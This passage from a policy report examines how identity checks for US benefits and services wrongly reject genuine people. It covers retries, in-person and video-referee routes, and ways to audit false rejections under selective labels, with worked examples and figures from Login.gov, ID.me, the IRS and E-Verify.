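An applicant needs only a few more minutes and better light for a guided retry. The retry costs the gatekeeper almost nothing, unless the vendor charges for each attempt. In tests by Howard and colleagues, a typical liveness check rejected about half as many real faces when staff guided people. Clear instructions may therefore prevent some failures, but they can't help when the portrait is too old to resemble its owner. Retries also help impostors. An impostor with a 5% chance of passing on each try has a 14% chance over three tries, if the tries are independent. Forgers can also learn what to fix from an app that explains exactly why it refused a card.

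A different document helps when the first one is worn, expired or missing. Login.gov began accepting passports in August 2025, according to Government Executive (2025), and planned to phase in passport cards from the end of July 2026, according to *New ID type* (2026), a notice to its partner agencies. Login.gov's December *Program Roadmap* (2025) cites research that one adult in ten has no valid driving licence or state identity card, while 94% have a licence or a passport. Accepting passports therefore reaches roughly four in ten of the people without a licence, but about 6% of adults have neither document. The gatekeeper also has to pay for software that reads the new document and learn to spot another kind of forgery.

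The gatekeeper can also ask the issuer whether the details on a document match its records. The applicant only has to consent. Login.gov checks passport details against the State Department's records. It made more than 400,000 attempts during the initial launch but has not published how many succeeded. The check can help someone whose card is genuine but photographs badly. However, it confirms only that the document exists, so a thief with stolen details will pass unless the face check stops them. It also can't help someone like Rosa in the earlier example, whose official record still has her old surname.

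### Video calls during the pandemic

A trusted referee looks at the applicant's documents on a video call and compares the person with the photographs. ID.me, the vendor that California and many other states hired, required either two strong documents, such as a passport and a driving licence, or one strong document and two weaker ones. The applicant also needed a camera, a good connection and time to wait.

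By ID.me's own account to Congress (2022), 85% to 90% of the people it verified got through online in minutes, and referees had verified more than 4.3 million others. Referees played a much larger role in Maine. ID.me's *MDOL Verification Summary Report 4.18.22* (2022), sent to the state's labour department, shows that they verified 4,972 of the 11,807 people who got through over about a year, or 42%. States often sent ID.me claimants whom they already suspected of fraud, which may explain some of the difference.

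The Maine figures also give a rough recovery rate. Of the 15,683 people who started, 8,820 did not verify online and were no longer being processed. Referees verified 56% of these 8,820. Many of the others may have been fraudsters. If ID.me identified the fraudsters correctly, the referees recovered 82% of the genuine people. The true rate is probably between 56% and 82%, provided that the referees let few impostors through. Both figures are higher than the 48% in the example.

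ID.me gave Maine a "true pass rate" of 88.8% to 92.9%, although only 75.4% of the people who had started at least eight days earlier had verified their identity. The difference depends on whom the company left out:

| Calculation | Share who passed |
|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 75.4% |
| Leaving out people who gave up and everyone ID.me considered fraudulent | 92.9% |
| The same, but counting unsuccessful people whom ID.me only "suspected" of fraud | 88.8% |
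| Counting people who gave up, and assuming half of those labelled as fraud were genuine | 83% |

In the last row, which is hypothetical, 17% of genuine people stay excluded, more than twice the 7% implied by the company's best figure. Outside evidence does not settle the question, because the 20% failure rate that auditors found for ID.me in California also includes fraudsters.

Two early projects show that few people may respond when offered a second route. In July 2020 Florida told about 52,000 claimants whom its fraud tools had flagged that they could verify their identity through ID.me. According to the company, 26% tried and 86% of those passed. Georgia notified about 78,000 people, of whom roughly 19,000 tried and more than 14,000 passed. Most of those who didn't respond may have been thieves. But even if four in five of Florida's non-responders were thieves, and so was everyone who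 tried and failed, only 60% of the genuine claimants used the route.

### Hours in the queue

In April 2021 the average wait for an ID.me referee was four hours or more in 14 of 21 states, according to a US House investigation (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait*, 2022). That month the company told the tax authority, which was considering a contract, that waits were about two hours. It had also stopped letting people book appointments because it considered appointments inefficient.

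ID.me gave the committees its monthly averages, in minutes:

| Month | California | New Jersey | North Dakota | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 252 | no data | 174 | no data |
| April 2021 | 281 | 6 | 575 | 1 |
| July 2021 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| January 2022 | 120 | 95 | 89 | 3 |

The average wait for a referee in California was four hours in January 2021, when the state required 1.1 million people to prove their identity. The averages leave out anyone who gave up before reaching a referee.

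The subcommittee gave a weak explanation for New Jersey's six-minute wait, which was that another company's in-person service took some of the load. Mississippi's average wait was even shorter, and in January 2022 New Jersey's claimants waited about as long as people in most other states, even though ID.me itself was by then offering in-person appointments there.

ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, told Higgins in *ID.ME Says There Has Been Massive Unemployment Benefits Fraud* that the surges happened because states sent months of claims at once. Hall said that waits had since fallen below 30 minutes and denied that anyone was waiting days or weeks. Some claimants described much longer delays. A delivery driver in Maryland said that ID.me had confused her with someone in Texas and took four months to correct the mistake. These accounts do not show how common long delays were, but they show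 that average time in the queue can leave out most of a person's delay.

A referee told Higgins that they spoke to about 45 people in an eight-hour shift, or one every 11 minutes. At an assumed $25 an hour, each call costs about $4.40 in wages. For comparison, Login.gov charged agencies $3 for each newly verified user in 2025. Preparing for a surge is harder. If 10% to 15% of the 1.1 million Californians had needed a call, handling those calls in two weeks would have taken roughly 245 to 370 referees doing no other work.

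Referees can mistakenly admit impostors. A criminal can hold a forged card up to the camera, use live face-swapping software or talk the referee into making an exception. ID.me's contracts may add to the risk, because government agencies paid the company only when someone verified successfully or logged in. This gave the company a reason to help genuine applicants, but also to pass doubtful ones unless the agency penalised it for fraud.

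Sending people straight to a referee can help those who cannot take a usable selfie. ID.me (2022) later told Congress that by May 2022 it had agreed to offer this option to applicants at several agencies, including California's unemployment department. The option spares blind applicants, for example, a failed selfie attempt, but it doesn't shorten the queue for a referee.

### A visit to the post office

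Login.gov began piloting identity checks at post offices in February 2023 for people who could not verify online, according to Nextgov's *GSA issues a ‘roadmap’ for Login.gov's future* (2023). It now offers them at more than 18,000 locations, though only for some agencies. Login.gov reports that 99% of the public live within 10 miles of a post office and that staff turned away 1% of visitors for insufficient or invalid evidence.

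The 1% is not the failure rate of the whole route. Before the visit, an applicant must enter a state identity card number, a Social Security number and a phone number. Login.gov runs its record checks before issuing a barcode, which expires after 30 days, according to *Identity Verification*, Cruz Cain's 2026 testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. At the counter, the clerk checks the name and address and compares the photo with the visitor (GAO, *Identity Verification*, 2025). Login.gov emails the result later, and the clerk never sees it (Login.gov help page, *Verify your identity in person*).

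The visit therefore solves the problem of a bad phone camera, but not of a missing card or a mismatched record. The 1% leaves out people who never received a barcode, never made the trip or failed after the visit. Living within 10 miles of a post office doesn't help someone who is housebound or would lose a day's pay to go.

Login.gov has not published how many people the visits recovered, or its overall pass rate. Its director, Hanna Kim, said in Nextgov's *GSA's identity service on track to meet key standards, program director says* (2024) that experts define the rate in several ways and that people might quote a figure out of context. Partner agencies receive their own rates. One such agency, the Small Business Administration, reported that 30% to 40% of attempts to create an account failed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Prods GSA to Address Agency Concerns With Login.gov*. It isn't clear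 how many of those failed attempts were by genuine people.

In-person visits are expensive for a gatekeeper that has no service counters of its own, but they make large-scale fraud difficult. A thief has to show up each time with a forged card that combines the thief's own photo with a real person's details.

Login.gov has been slower to help people who can neither pass online nor travel. Its June *Program Roadmap* (2025) scheduled a trusted referee programme for April to September 2026 and warned that such a service would have to withstand deepfakes and attempts to manipulate staff. By August 2026, Login.gov expected to offer these people "alternative pathways" in 2027, according to its *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026).

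### Vouching, provisional access and appeal

Someone such as a caseworker or relative can vouch for an applicant who has no documents. The gatekeeper has to verify the voucher's identity and record whom they supported. A dishonest voucher could admit many impostors, so it makes sense to limit how many people each voucher can support. If the limit is five and each fraud costs $5,000, one dishonest voucher can cause at most $25,000 of losses. Vouching has the least evidence behind it of any second route, and it doesn't help isolated people who have no one to vouch for them.

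Provisional access lets an applicant use a service while checks continue. It asks nothing more of them, but its cost depends heavily on the base rate of fraud. Take a million applicants and the strict setting from the earlier example, which rejects 12% of genuine people and 95% of fraudsters. Suppose the agency pays everyone it rejects $300 a week for three weeks while it investigates:

| Base rate of fraud | Paid to genuine people | Paid to fraudsters |
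|---|---|---|
| 1% | $107 million | $9 million |
| 20% | $86 million | $171 million |

Thieves could also profit by using a $200 fake identity to claim a guaranteed $900, so an agency that advertised the payments could soon face a higher base rate of fraud. Limited access is safer when it involves no payout. A delivery platform could let a courier keep working while a person reviews a failed selfie, which would have spared Manjang much of his 139 days without work. The risk is that an unauthorised person keeps delivering during the review.

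To appeal, applicants must know about the decision, understand the reason for it and collect evidence, often while short of money. Appeals are expensive because staff must consider each case individually, though fraudsters seldom pursue them. Appeals also recover few people. In California, they restored fewer than 5% of the claims disqualified during the pandemic. Some standards require a way to challenge a decision, but an appeal is a poor substitute for a faster second route.

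### Can people correct a face matcher?

Several of these routes depend on a person's ability to compare faces. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well untrained people catch a matcher's false matches, or false positives. They took photo pairs from about nine million comparisons by four commercial algorithms. Each of 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. For the different-person pairs, the researchers chose the highest-scoring ones in each of three ranges, from a lower-security threshold to a stricter one.

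Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false positives from the lower-security range and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict matcher makes fewer false matches, but the pairs it wrongly matches look more alike, so reviewers find them harder to catch. The volunteers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between algorithms in the strictest range. A gatekeeper that changes its matcher may therefore need to test its reviewers again.

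The untrained volunteers did well to catch about 80% of the hardest false positives, but this does not show that reviewers can recognise genuine applicants who were wrongly rejected. The volunteers recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs, counting "not sure" as a refusal, although the algorithms had accepted every one of those pairs. A gatekeeper that asked such reviewers to confirm all its matches could therefore create new false rejections.

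The study included no same-person pairs that the software had rejected. In real identity checks, those pairs often involve a dark selfie or an old portrait, whereas all the photos in the study were well lit and taken from the front. Reviewers might do worse on poor photos, as the Uber reviewers did when they rejected Manjang's dark selfie. On the other hand, three quarters of the pairs in the study showed different people, which may have made volunteers too ready to answer "different". A trusted referee on a video call can also ask the applicant to move into better light and can examine other documents.

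The volunteers did not know what the software had decided, but real reviewers often do. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people working with an algorithm missed its errors or overrode its correct decisions, especially when the images were poor. They warn that seeing the algorithm's result may make reviewers less likely to catch a false match. Deferring to the algorithm could also lead reviewers to confirm a false rejection.

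Suppose a reviewer would recognise 67% of wrongly rejected people without help, but accepts the software's "no match" in a quarter of those cases. The reviewer then recognises only 50%. If 12% of genuine people fail at first and 60% of them try the second route, the final exclusion rate rises from 7.2% to 8.4%. A gatekeeper can avoid that increase with little effort by hiding the software's verdict until the reviewer has decided.

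## How can errors be audited when rejected people leave no record?

The most dependable method is to draw a random sample of rejected people, check their identities again in a different way, and publish the result as a range. The US Department of Labor has done something similar with denied unemployment claims since 2001, although it rechecks claimants' eligibility rather than their identity. Cheaper methods, such as counting complaints, mostly show the minimum number of errors or the step where they happen.

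### The missing outcomes

A firm that accepts a fraudster often finds out, because a debt goes unpaid or a victim complains. A false rejection produces no such signal. The applicant tries another firm or gives up, and the first firm records a failed identity check, as it would for a fraudster.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the gatekeeper's decisions determine which outcomes it can see. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, so the known outcomes come from people whom judges considered safe to release. Medical researchers had described a similar problem decades earlier, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, a study of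 those patients can misstate how accurate a diagnosis is.

Lenders call this problem reject inference, which means working out how rejected applicants would have repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a lender sees defaults only among people it approved who then took the loan.

False rejections are easier to audit in identity checks than in lending. When a lender refuses a borrower, nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. But whether Rosa is the person on her licence doesn't depend on what the software decided, so an auditor can still find out after she is rejected.

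### How a retrained model repeats its mistakes

Suppose 10,000 applicants a year use prepaid phones, and normally 2% of them are fraudulent. One year a criminal gang uses prepaid phones and the fraud rate reaches 30%. The gatekeeper trains a fraud model on that year's data, and the model rejects everyone with a prepaid phone. The gang moves on and the fraud rate falls back to 2%, but the model still rejects 9,800 genuine people a year.

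Retraining doesn't fix this, because the gatekeeper has no outcomes for anyone with a prepaid phone. If it leaves the rejected applicants out of the new data, the model has to extrapolate from other people, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns is not necessarily correct. If it counts them as frauds, the data will show a fraud rate of 100% among applicants with prepaid phones instead of the true 2%, and the new model will predict fraud for them even more confidently than the old one.

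Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that updated its model 500 times using only the loans it had approved. The model appeared to let through 1.4% bad loans when tested on approved loans, but about 21% when tested on a representative sample of applicants. More data improved the model, but it still did an average of six percentage points worse than one trained on every applicant's outcome.

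Retraining on accepted cases can also weaken fraud detection. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes a team that trains a model, blocks every payment scoring above 50, and trains a second model on fresh data a year later. The second model does much worse, mainly because the first had removed most of the obvious fraud from the data, though fraudsters may also have adapted. As Manapat notes in a summary of the talk, the new model therefore learns mostly from the kinds of fraud that the old one missed.

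Statistical corrections can help when the gatekeeper accepted some people who resemble those it rejected, by giving the accepted people's outcomes extra weight. They fail when nobody similar was accepted, as with the prepaid phones. They can also fail when a human reviewer acted on information that nobody recorded. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values and needs further assumptions to narrow it to a single figure.

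Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants could modestly improve a lender's model. They found a larger benefit from measuring the existing model's performance properly, which raised profit by about 8% when a lender used the results to decide how many people to accept.

### Complaints and appeals

Successful complaints and appeals give only a minimum count of the people wrongly rejected, because they leave out anyone who never complained.

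E-Verify, the US system that employers use to check whether new staff may work in the country, compares a worker's details with government records. If they don't match, the worker receives a provisional rejection, which they can contest and which becomes final if they don't clear it up. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), by the outside research firm Westat, found that 0.3% of the workers eventually confirmed as authorised had first received a provisional rejection. That figure is a minimum, because it leaves out authorised workers who never cleared up a mistaken rejection.

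By definition, the 0.3% error rate leaves out authorised workers whom E-Verify never cleared. Westat used a statistical model to estimate that 6% of final rejections were also wrong, which is about 11,000 of the 191,000 issued in the 2009 financial year. USCIS, which runs the system, published counts in its *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* that imply 15,000, or 8%. There were 8.2 million cases that year, so adding either number would raise the error rate to between 0.45% and 0.5%.

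Many of these workers had no real chance to complain, because some employers didn't tell them about the provisional rejection or explain it clearly. According to USCIS, if every employer had done both, only about 1% of final rejections would have been wrong.

The estimate is old and depends on the model's assumptions, but a witness before the House Education and Workforce Committee still cited it in December 2025.

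### Drop-off by step

The gatekeeper can count how many people leave at each step with little effort. If 10,000 people start, 9,400 get past the licence photo and 8,500 get past the selfie, then 600 left at the licence photo and 900 at the selfie. The gatekeeper can then compare phones. If 3% of people with one model stop at the selfie and 15% of people with another do, the app probably works badly on the second phone.

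The count can't show how many of those people were genuine. Some were thieves who gave up, and some were customers who changed their minds. Thieves may also prefer certain phones, which would make a working app look faulty. Drop-off therefore helps locate a fault quickly, but it doesn't set a minimum or maximum for the false rejection rate.

### Volunteers and live testers

Researchers who run volunteer studies, such as the one by Fatima and colleagues, know who is genuine, but they miss people who give up, and they usually leave out the record lookup and the fraud score.

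An auditor can fill that gap by recruiting testers, confirming their identities in person, and asking them to apply through the ordinary website on their own phones. Neither the vendor nor the gatekeeper's front-line staff know which applications are tests. The results cover the whole process at its current threshold. Testers who fail can also try the second route and time how long it takes.

Live tests are small. If a service wrongly rejects 10% of genuine applicants, a test with 300 people could easily measure anything from about 7% to 13%. Each tester can usually enrol only once per service, so the auditor needs new people to repeat a test. Paid testers are also likely to persist longer than ordinary applicants, and people whose identity the auditor cannot confirm cannot take part.

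An auditor can partly correct for this by recruiting people whom other studies miss, such as blind people and owners of cheap phones. Applying for a benefit a tester isn't entitled to could be a false claim, so a few senior people at the relying party need to know about the test and agree where each application stops.

### Re-checking a random sample

Each week, American states draw random samples of the unemployment claims they have paid and denied, under a programme described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each state reviews about 150 denials a year of each of three kinds: those for too little past income, those for the way the job ended, and those for any other reason, such as failing to look for work. Trained investigators gather the facts again from the claimant, the employer and other sources, but they examine only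 the reason for the denial. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) shows that the programme was still running in December 2025.

The results suggest that wrong denials are common. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a briefing from the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper. In 2023, 11% of denials for too little income were improper nationally, affecting about 161,000 people. The rate was 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. The state figures come from only 134 and 146 cases, so either could be off by seven or eight points by chance, but both are clearly above the national rate.

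Even a small sample can be enough to find the main cause of errors. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in this kind of denial. Similarly, a gatekeeper that re-checked 150 rejected applicants could learn whether most of its errors came from, for example, old surnames in the record lookup.

The programme provides little information about identity checks, however. It covers only the permanent unemployment schemes, so it left out the temporary pandemic benefit, where most of California's suspected fraud occurred. There are no results on denials for 2021, when California was making hundreds of thousands of claimants prove their identity. And the published categories don't separate identity failures from other denials.

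In the 2024 report, investigators completed their investigations of about 98% of the sampled denials, even though they didn't interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the type of denial. They could do this because employers can confirm a worker's wages. In an identity audit, many more cases would stay unresolved when people don't respond, because no employer can confirm who was holding the phone during a selfie check.

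### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a service and it rejects 12,000. An auditor picks 400 of the rejected people at random and invites them to prove their identity by another route, such as an in-person visit. Of the 400, 221 prove genuine, 39 turn out not to be, and 140 never reply.

The audit can't say what share of the 12,000 were genuine without an assumption about the 140:

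| Assumption about people who never replied | Genuine share of rejections | People wrongly rejected | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fraudulent | 55% | 6,630 | 7.0% |
| Same mix as those who replied | 85% | 10,200 | 10.4% |
| All genuine | 90% | 10,830 | 11.0% |

The rates in the last column are based on the assumption that nearly all of the 88,000 accepted people were genuine. In the top row, for example, the rate is 6,630 ÷ (6,630 + 88,000). The auditor can therefore report that the false rejection rate is between about 7% and 11% without guessing about the silent group.

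With a sample of 400 people, chance widens the range for the genuine share from 55–90% to 50–93%. Quadrupling the sample would halve that extra margin but wouldn't narrow the gap between 55% and 90%, which comes entirely from people who didn't reply. The money is better spent on finding them. If phone calls and home visits reached 100 of the 140 who didn't reply, and 80 of those proved genuine, the range would narrow to 75–85%, or a false rejection rate of 9.3% to 10.4%.

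The second route must be independent of the first, or the audit will record genuine people as frauds when the same problem makes them fail both. If the second route is too lax, the audit will count impostors as genuine.

### Why silence is not evidence of fraud

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds tax refunds that its filters flag as possible identity theft. It usually sends one letter asking the taxpayer to prove their identity, and if nobody replies, it presumes that a thief filed the return.

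The filters stopped 4.4 million returns in 2024, according to *IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS. Of these, 2.4 million were legitimate, the IRS had confirmed 185,000 as identity theft, and about 1.8 million were in neither group. By the method in the worked example, between 55% and 96% of the stopped returns were genuine. By the lower count, the IRS wrongly stopped only about 1.4% of all returns. Taxpayers who prove their identity receive their refunds, so most of these errors end in a delayed refund.

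For *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024), the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, studied people who had never answered the letter about their 2020 return. It identified about 88,000 who were probably genuine, mainly because the IRS had raised no suspicion about their return for the following year. It then wrote twice to a random sample of nearly 4,000 of them, offering help.

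Of those who got the letters, 7.2% later proved their identity, compared with 3.1% of the other 84,000. The two groups had proved their identity at almost the same rate beforehand, so the letters very probably caused the difference. Sending letters to the other 84,000 might have led roughly 3,400 more people to prove their identity.

The researchers chose people who looked legitimate, so the 7.2% isn't the genuine share of everyone who never replied, and the other 93% were probably not all thieves. If most of the sample was genuine, most genuine people stayed silent even after two more letters. They had reasons not to respond, since the letters arrived about three years late, around 1,100 of the people had apparently moved or did not receive them, and a recorded message warned callers that they might wait four weeks for a reply.

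Separately, the service found 49,510 returns for 2020 that the IRS had set aside because it got no reply, and later accepted as legitimate. It took those taxpayers an average of 18 months to prove their identity.

The median income on the returns was also higher among people who responded to the letters ($16,300) than among those who didn't ($6,700). An audit that counts silence as fraud will therefore miss wrong rejections most often among the poorest applicants. It will also make a gatekeeper that writes confusing letters look more accurate, because it counts every genuine person who ignores a letter as a fraud correctly caught.

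### Letting a few rejected people through

A gatekeeper can also accept a small random share of the people it would normally reject and see what they do. Stripe did this with card payments. In Manapat's simplified example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the blocking limit, and the company lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Each represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the company can estimate that 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and 20,000 were legitimate. Another 890,000 legitimate payments score below the limit, so the system wrongly blocks about 2.2% of all legitimate payments.

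Letting through a flat 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe's method instead lets through more payments just above the limit and very few at the top of the scale, then weights each one by one divided by its chance of getting through. A payment with a 20% chance counts as five, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. Rare payments with large weights make the estimate unstable, so a company that wants a precise figure has to accept more fraud. Manapat suggests treating the fraud as a budget, for example $10,000 a month.

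The people let through don't have to answer a letter, so nobody is missed for failing to reply. But a fraudster nobody detects is counted as a genuine customer. The method also costs more than re-checking. If the gatekeeper in the worked example let through 600 (5%) of its 12,000 rejected applicants, about 60 to 270 of them would be fraudsters. At $5,000 each, the losses would be $0.3 million to $1.3 million.

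The experiment may also harm other people. If a benefits agency knowingly pays a suspected thief, the person whose name the thief used may receive the tax bill. The method suits services that can limit the harm by capping transactions, delaying withdrawals or watching the account closely. A benefits agency should re-check rejected people instead. A gatekeeper can also exclude people with plainly forged documents from the experiment, but it then learns nothing about errors in that group.

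An identity audit should also sample people from the same weeks as the rejections it describes. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on 1,967 loans that a lender in Spain had approved at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved normally. The lender's usual rejections can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had defaulted, the default rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from another period.

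### Linking rejections to later records

Later official records sometimes show that a rejected person was probably genuine. For example, a rejected claimant may file an ordinary tax return the next year, or pass the same agency's check with a new licence. The auditor can search for such evidence for every rejection, instead of a sample, without contacting anybody.

The method finds only people who reappear in the records. It can't resolve the cases of people who stop working, leave the country or earn too little to file a return. Matching errors also affect the same people who failed the original lookup. If Rosa's old surname caused the first check to fail, the auditor's search may fail for the same reason.

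A more serious problem is that a match can show that Rosa exists but not that she made the application, because a thief using her name would match the same records. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reduced this risk by requiring the tax withheld on the suspicious return to agree closely with the employer's figure, which a thief is less likely to know. Its letters still reached some victims of identity theft. By mistake, it also wrote to a few people who had not received the next year's refund either. Of the three who responded, two were victims.

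Linked records are therefore best for deciding whom to contact first. The IRS could write again to anyone whose later return raises no suspicion, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service recommends.

### Results by group without a register of everyone

A gatekeeper doesn't need to record every applicant's race or disability to find out whether it rejects some groups more often. It can ask two samples of people, one wrongly rejected and one accepted. Suppose the audit finds that 8,000 people were wrongly rejected and 88,000 were accepted, and that group B makes up 30% of the first sample and 15% of the second:

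| Group | Wrongly rejected | Accepted | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2,400 | 13,200 | 15.4% |
| Everyone else | 5,600 | 74,800 | 7.0% |

A few hundred voluntary answers in each sample are enough to show a gap this large. A separate research body can hold the answers under case numbers and give the gatekeeper only the totals, omitting those for any group so small that a reader could identify its members.

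Different reply rates can mislead an auditor who compares groups. Suppose the auditor samples 300 rejected people from each of two groups, and 30 in each prove to be frauds. In the first group 180 prove genuine and 90 don't reply, while in the second 120 prove genuine and 150 don't reply. If the auditor counted silence as fraud, 60% of the rejections in the first group and 40% in the second would appear wrong, making the check look more accurate for the second group. But any of the people who didn't reply could be genuine, so the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 90% in the first group and from 40% to 90% in the second. The auditor therefore can't tell which group has more wrong rejections. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that when some outcomes are missing, gaps between groups in error rates can't be determined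 exactly without further assumptions.

Some auditors guess a person's group from their surname or neighbourhood instead of asking. Wrong guesses tend to make the gaps between groups look smaller. If a check rejects 10% of genuine people in one group and 20% in another of the same size, and the guess is wrong for one person in five in each group, the measured rates will be 12% and 18%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

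Auditors can avoid this problem by using information already on the application. Westat could compare workers by citizenship status because the employment form asks for it. Westat found that 0.2% of US citizens were provisionally rejected by mistake, compared with 0.7% of permanent residents and 4.2% of other authorised noncitizens.

The Labor Department's form for each sampled denial has fields for race, sex and date of birth, but none for language. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) argues that measuring wrong denials by race, gender or language would require more data. Each state's sample has about 150 denials of each kind, too few to measure error rates for most groups, but several years of results from all states might be enough.

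### Who should run the audit and what to publish

The vendor shouldn't judge its own rejections, and an agency that has promised to cut fraud isn't neutral either. An audit's result can depend on who defines an error. USCIS does not count a provisional rejection of an authorised worker as a mistake, on the grounds that the system accurately flagged a mismatch in the data. An outside auditor can count it as one because the worker was entitled to the job.

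An inspector general, or a contractor who reports to someone other than the gatekeeper's managers, is better placed to audit rejections. The auditor needs access to the list of rejections and must choose the sample itself. Even an inspector general's audit may leave gaps. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that the IRS processed returns within 13 days on average once taxpayers had proved their identity, but it didn't assess how long taxpayers took to prove it.

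In 2024 comments to NIST, ID.me proposed that any agency or vendor that wants to adapt the federal guidelines should have to measure its pass, failure, abandonment and fraud rates, along with the time and cost per user. It added that agencies could break the figures down by demographic group and that an independent body could assess them. The company also objected that a vendor with 50 federal customers could face 50 separate fraud reviews a year, and wanted agencies to share results. One shared audit would be cheaper than 50, but it should report results for each agency separately, since agencies' applicants and thresholds differ.

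The pass rate that ID.me proposed is "net of fraud", and the Maine figures showed how much such a rate depends on who gets the fraud label. A useful audit report would instead give the raw numbers:

- how many people started, finished, failed and gave up at each step
- how many rejected people the auditor sampled, and how many proved genuine, proved fraudulent or never replied
- the resulting range for the false rejection rate, with the false acceptance rate at the same threshold
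- how many people remained excluded after retries and second routes, and how long the others waited
- how many people the gatekeeper released without ever confirming who they were

The IRS needs the last of these. Over three years it released almost 634,000 flagged returns without confirming the taxpayer's identity, because later analysis suggested a low risk of theft. Counting these returns as either confirmed genuine or fraudulent would distort the result.

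Regular publication also makes it possible to measure the effect of a new rule. The IRS recently widened its filters for one category of taxpayer, which TIGTA does not name. Returns stopped in that category rose from 78,000 to 263,000 in a year, while the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. About 114,000 of the 185,000 extra returns were therefore legitimate. That is 62%, compared with 22% before the change, a larger difference than the 50% average suggests.

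### Consent and privacy

Rejected applicants have no contract with the organization that rejected them, and some will be angry with it. An auditor who contacts them is using a phone number or address they supplied for another purpose. The fairest approach is to tell every applicant at the start that an auditor may contact a few of them, let them refuse, and immediately give access to the service to anyone found to be genuine, so that they benefit from taking part.

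People must be able to decline an audit without being penalised. In the unemployment programme, a claimant who doesn't answer the auditor in full can have their benefits interrupted, according to WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit*. That probably raises the response rate, but it can also cause more of the wrong denials the audit is meant to find. The auditor should report people who decline as unresolved cases and shouldn't tell the gatekeeper who they are.

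A letter sent to the address in official records is more likely to reach the person whose name was used than one sent to the address on the application, which a thief may have entered. That person can say whether they applied, and a victim may first learn of the theft from the letter. But someone else could open it and learn that a person in the household applied for a benefit or a loan, so auditors should mention neither until the recipient gets in touch.

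Privacy rules can also prevent an audit by making the evidence unavailable, as they did for a time with Manjang's selfie. A gatekeeper could decide on the day of each rejection whether to include it in the audit sample, give the sampled files to the auditor with a fixed deletion date, and delete the rest on its usual schedule unless the person has complained or appealed. Keeping every rejected applicant's face and documents for years would also preserve the evidence, but it would create a worse privacy problem.

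## What do standards and laws require?

An identity check can meet every error limit in the US government's technical standard and still reject more than one in ten genuine people. The laws covered here set no error limits, but they give rejected people notice, reasons or a chance to object. Only some of these rights apply to people who never became customers.

### Error limits in the federal guidelines

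Temoshok and colleagues wrote the July 2025 guidelines for federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. Other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. The word "SHALL" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. The required limits are:

| Step | Genuine people wrongly rejected | Fraud wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Document test | at most 10% of the documents processed | at most 10% of the fakes processed |
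| Face match | at most 1 in 100 | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Liveness check | no limit | under 7% of attacks |
| Detection of forged images | no limit | no limit |
| Record lookup and fraud score | no limit | no limit |

Some secondary sources give the limit for wrongly rejected faces as 5%. That was the minimum standard in the 2025 DHS Rally, and it is five times the limit in the guidelines.

Suppose a system only just meets the limits for documents and faces, and failures at the two steps are independent:

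false rejection rate = 1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 0.109, or 10.9%

Adding a liveness check that rejects 5% of real faces, the most that the Rally's minimum standard allowed, gives:

false rejection rate = 1 − (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.154, or 15.4%

That is about the range of the four better products in the GSA study. Unusable photographs would raise the rate, because the document limit doesn't count them. If 5% of licence photos and 5% of selfies were unusable, which the Rally's minimum also allowed, the system would reject 23.6% of genuine people. A provider with good components will do much better, but the guidelines don't require it to.

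The lack of a limit on rejected real faces matters because the limit on attacks is strict. According to Paravision, 11 of the 12 passive liveness products in the Rally let through about 14% of attacks or more, at least twice what the guidelines permit. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the guidelines count attacks that get past the face match as well. Even so, many vendors will probably have to tighten their liveness checks. A provider whose check rejected a third of real faces could still comply, as long as it assessed the difficulty this caused users and documented what it did about it.

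The rules on forged images are similarly one-sided. A provider must test its detection software on forged and genuine images to learn how often it makes each kind of mistake. If relying parties ask, the provider must tell them how many forgeries the software missed, but it doesn't have to tell them how many genuine images the software flagged.

### Why the 25% rule is hard to check

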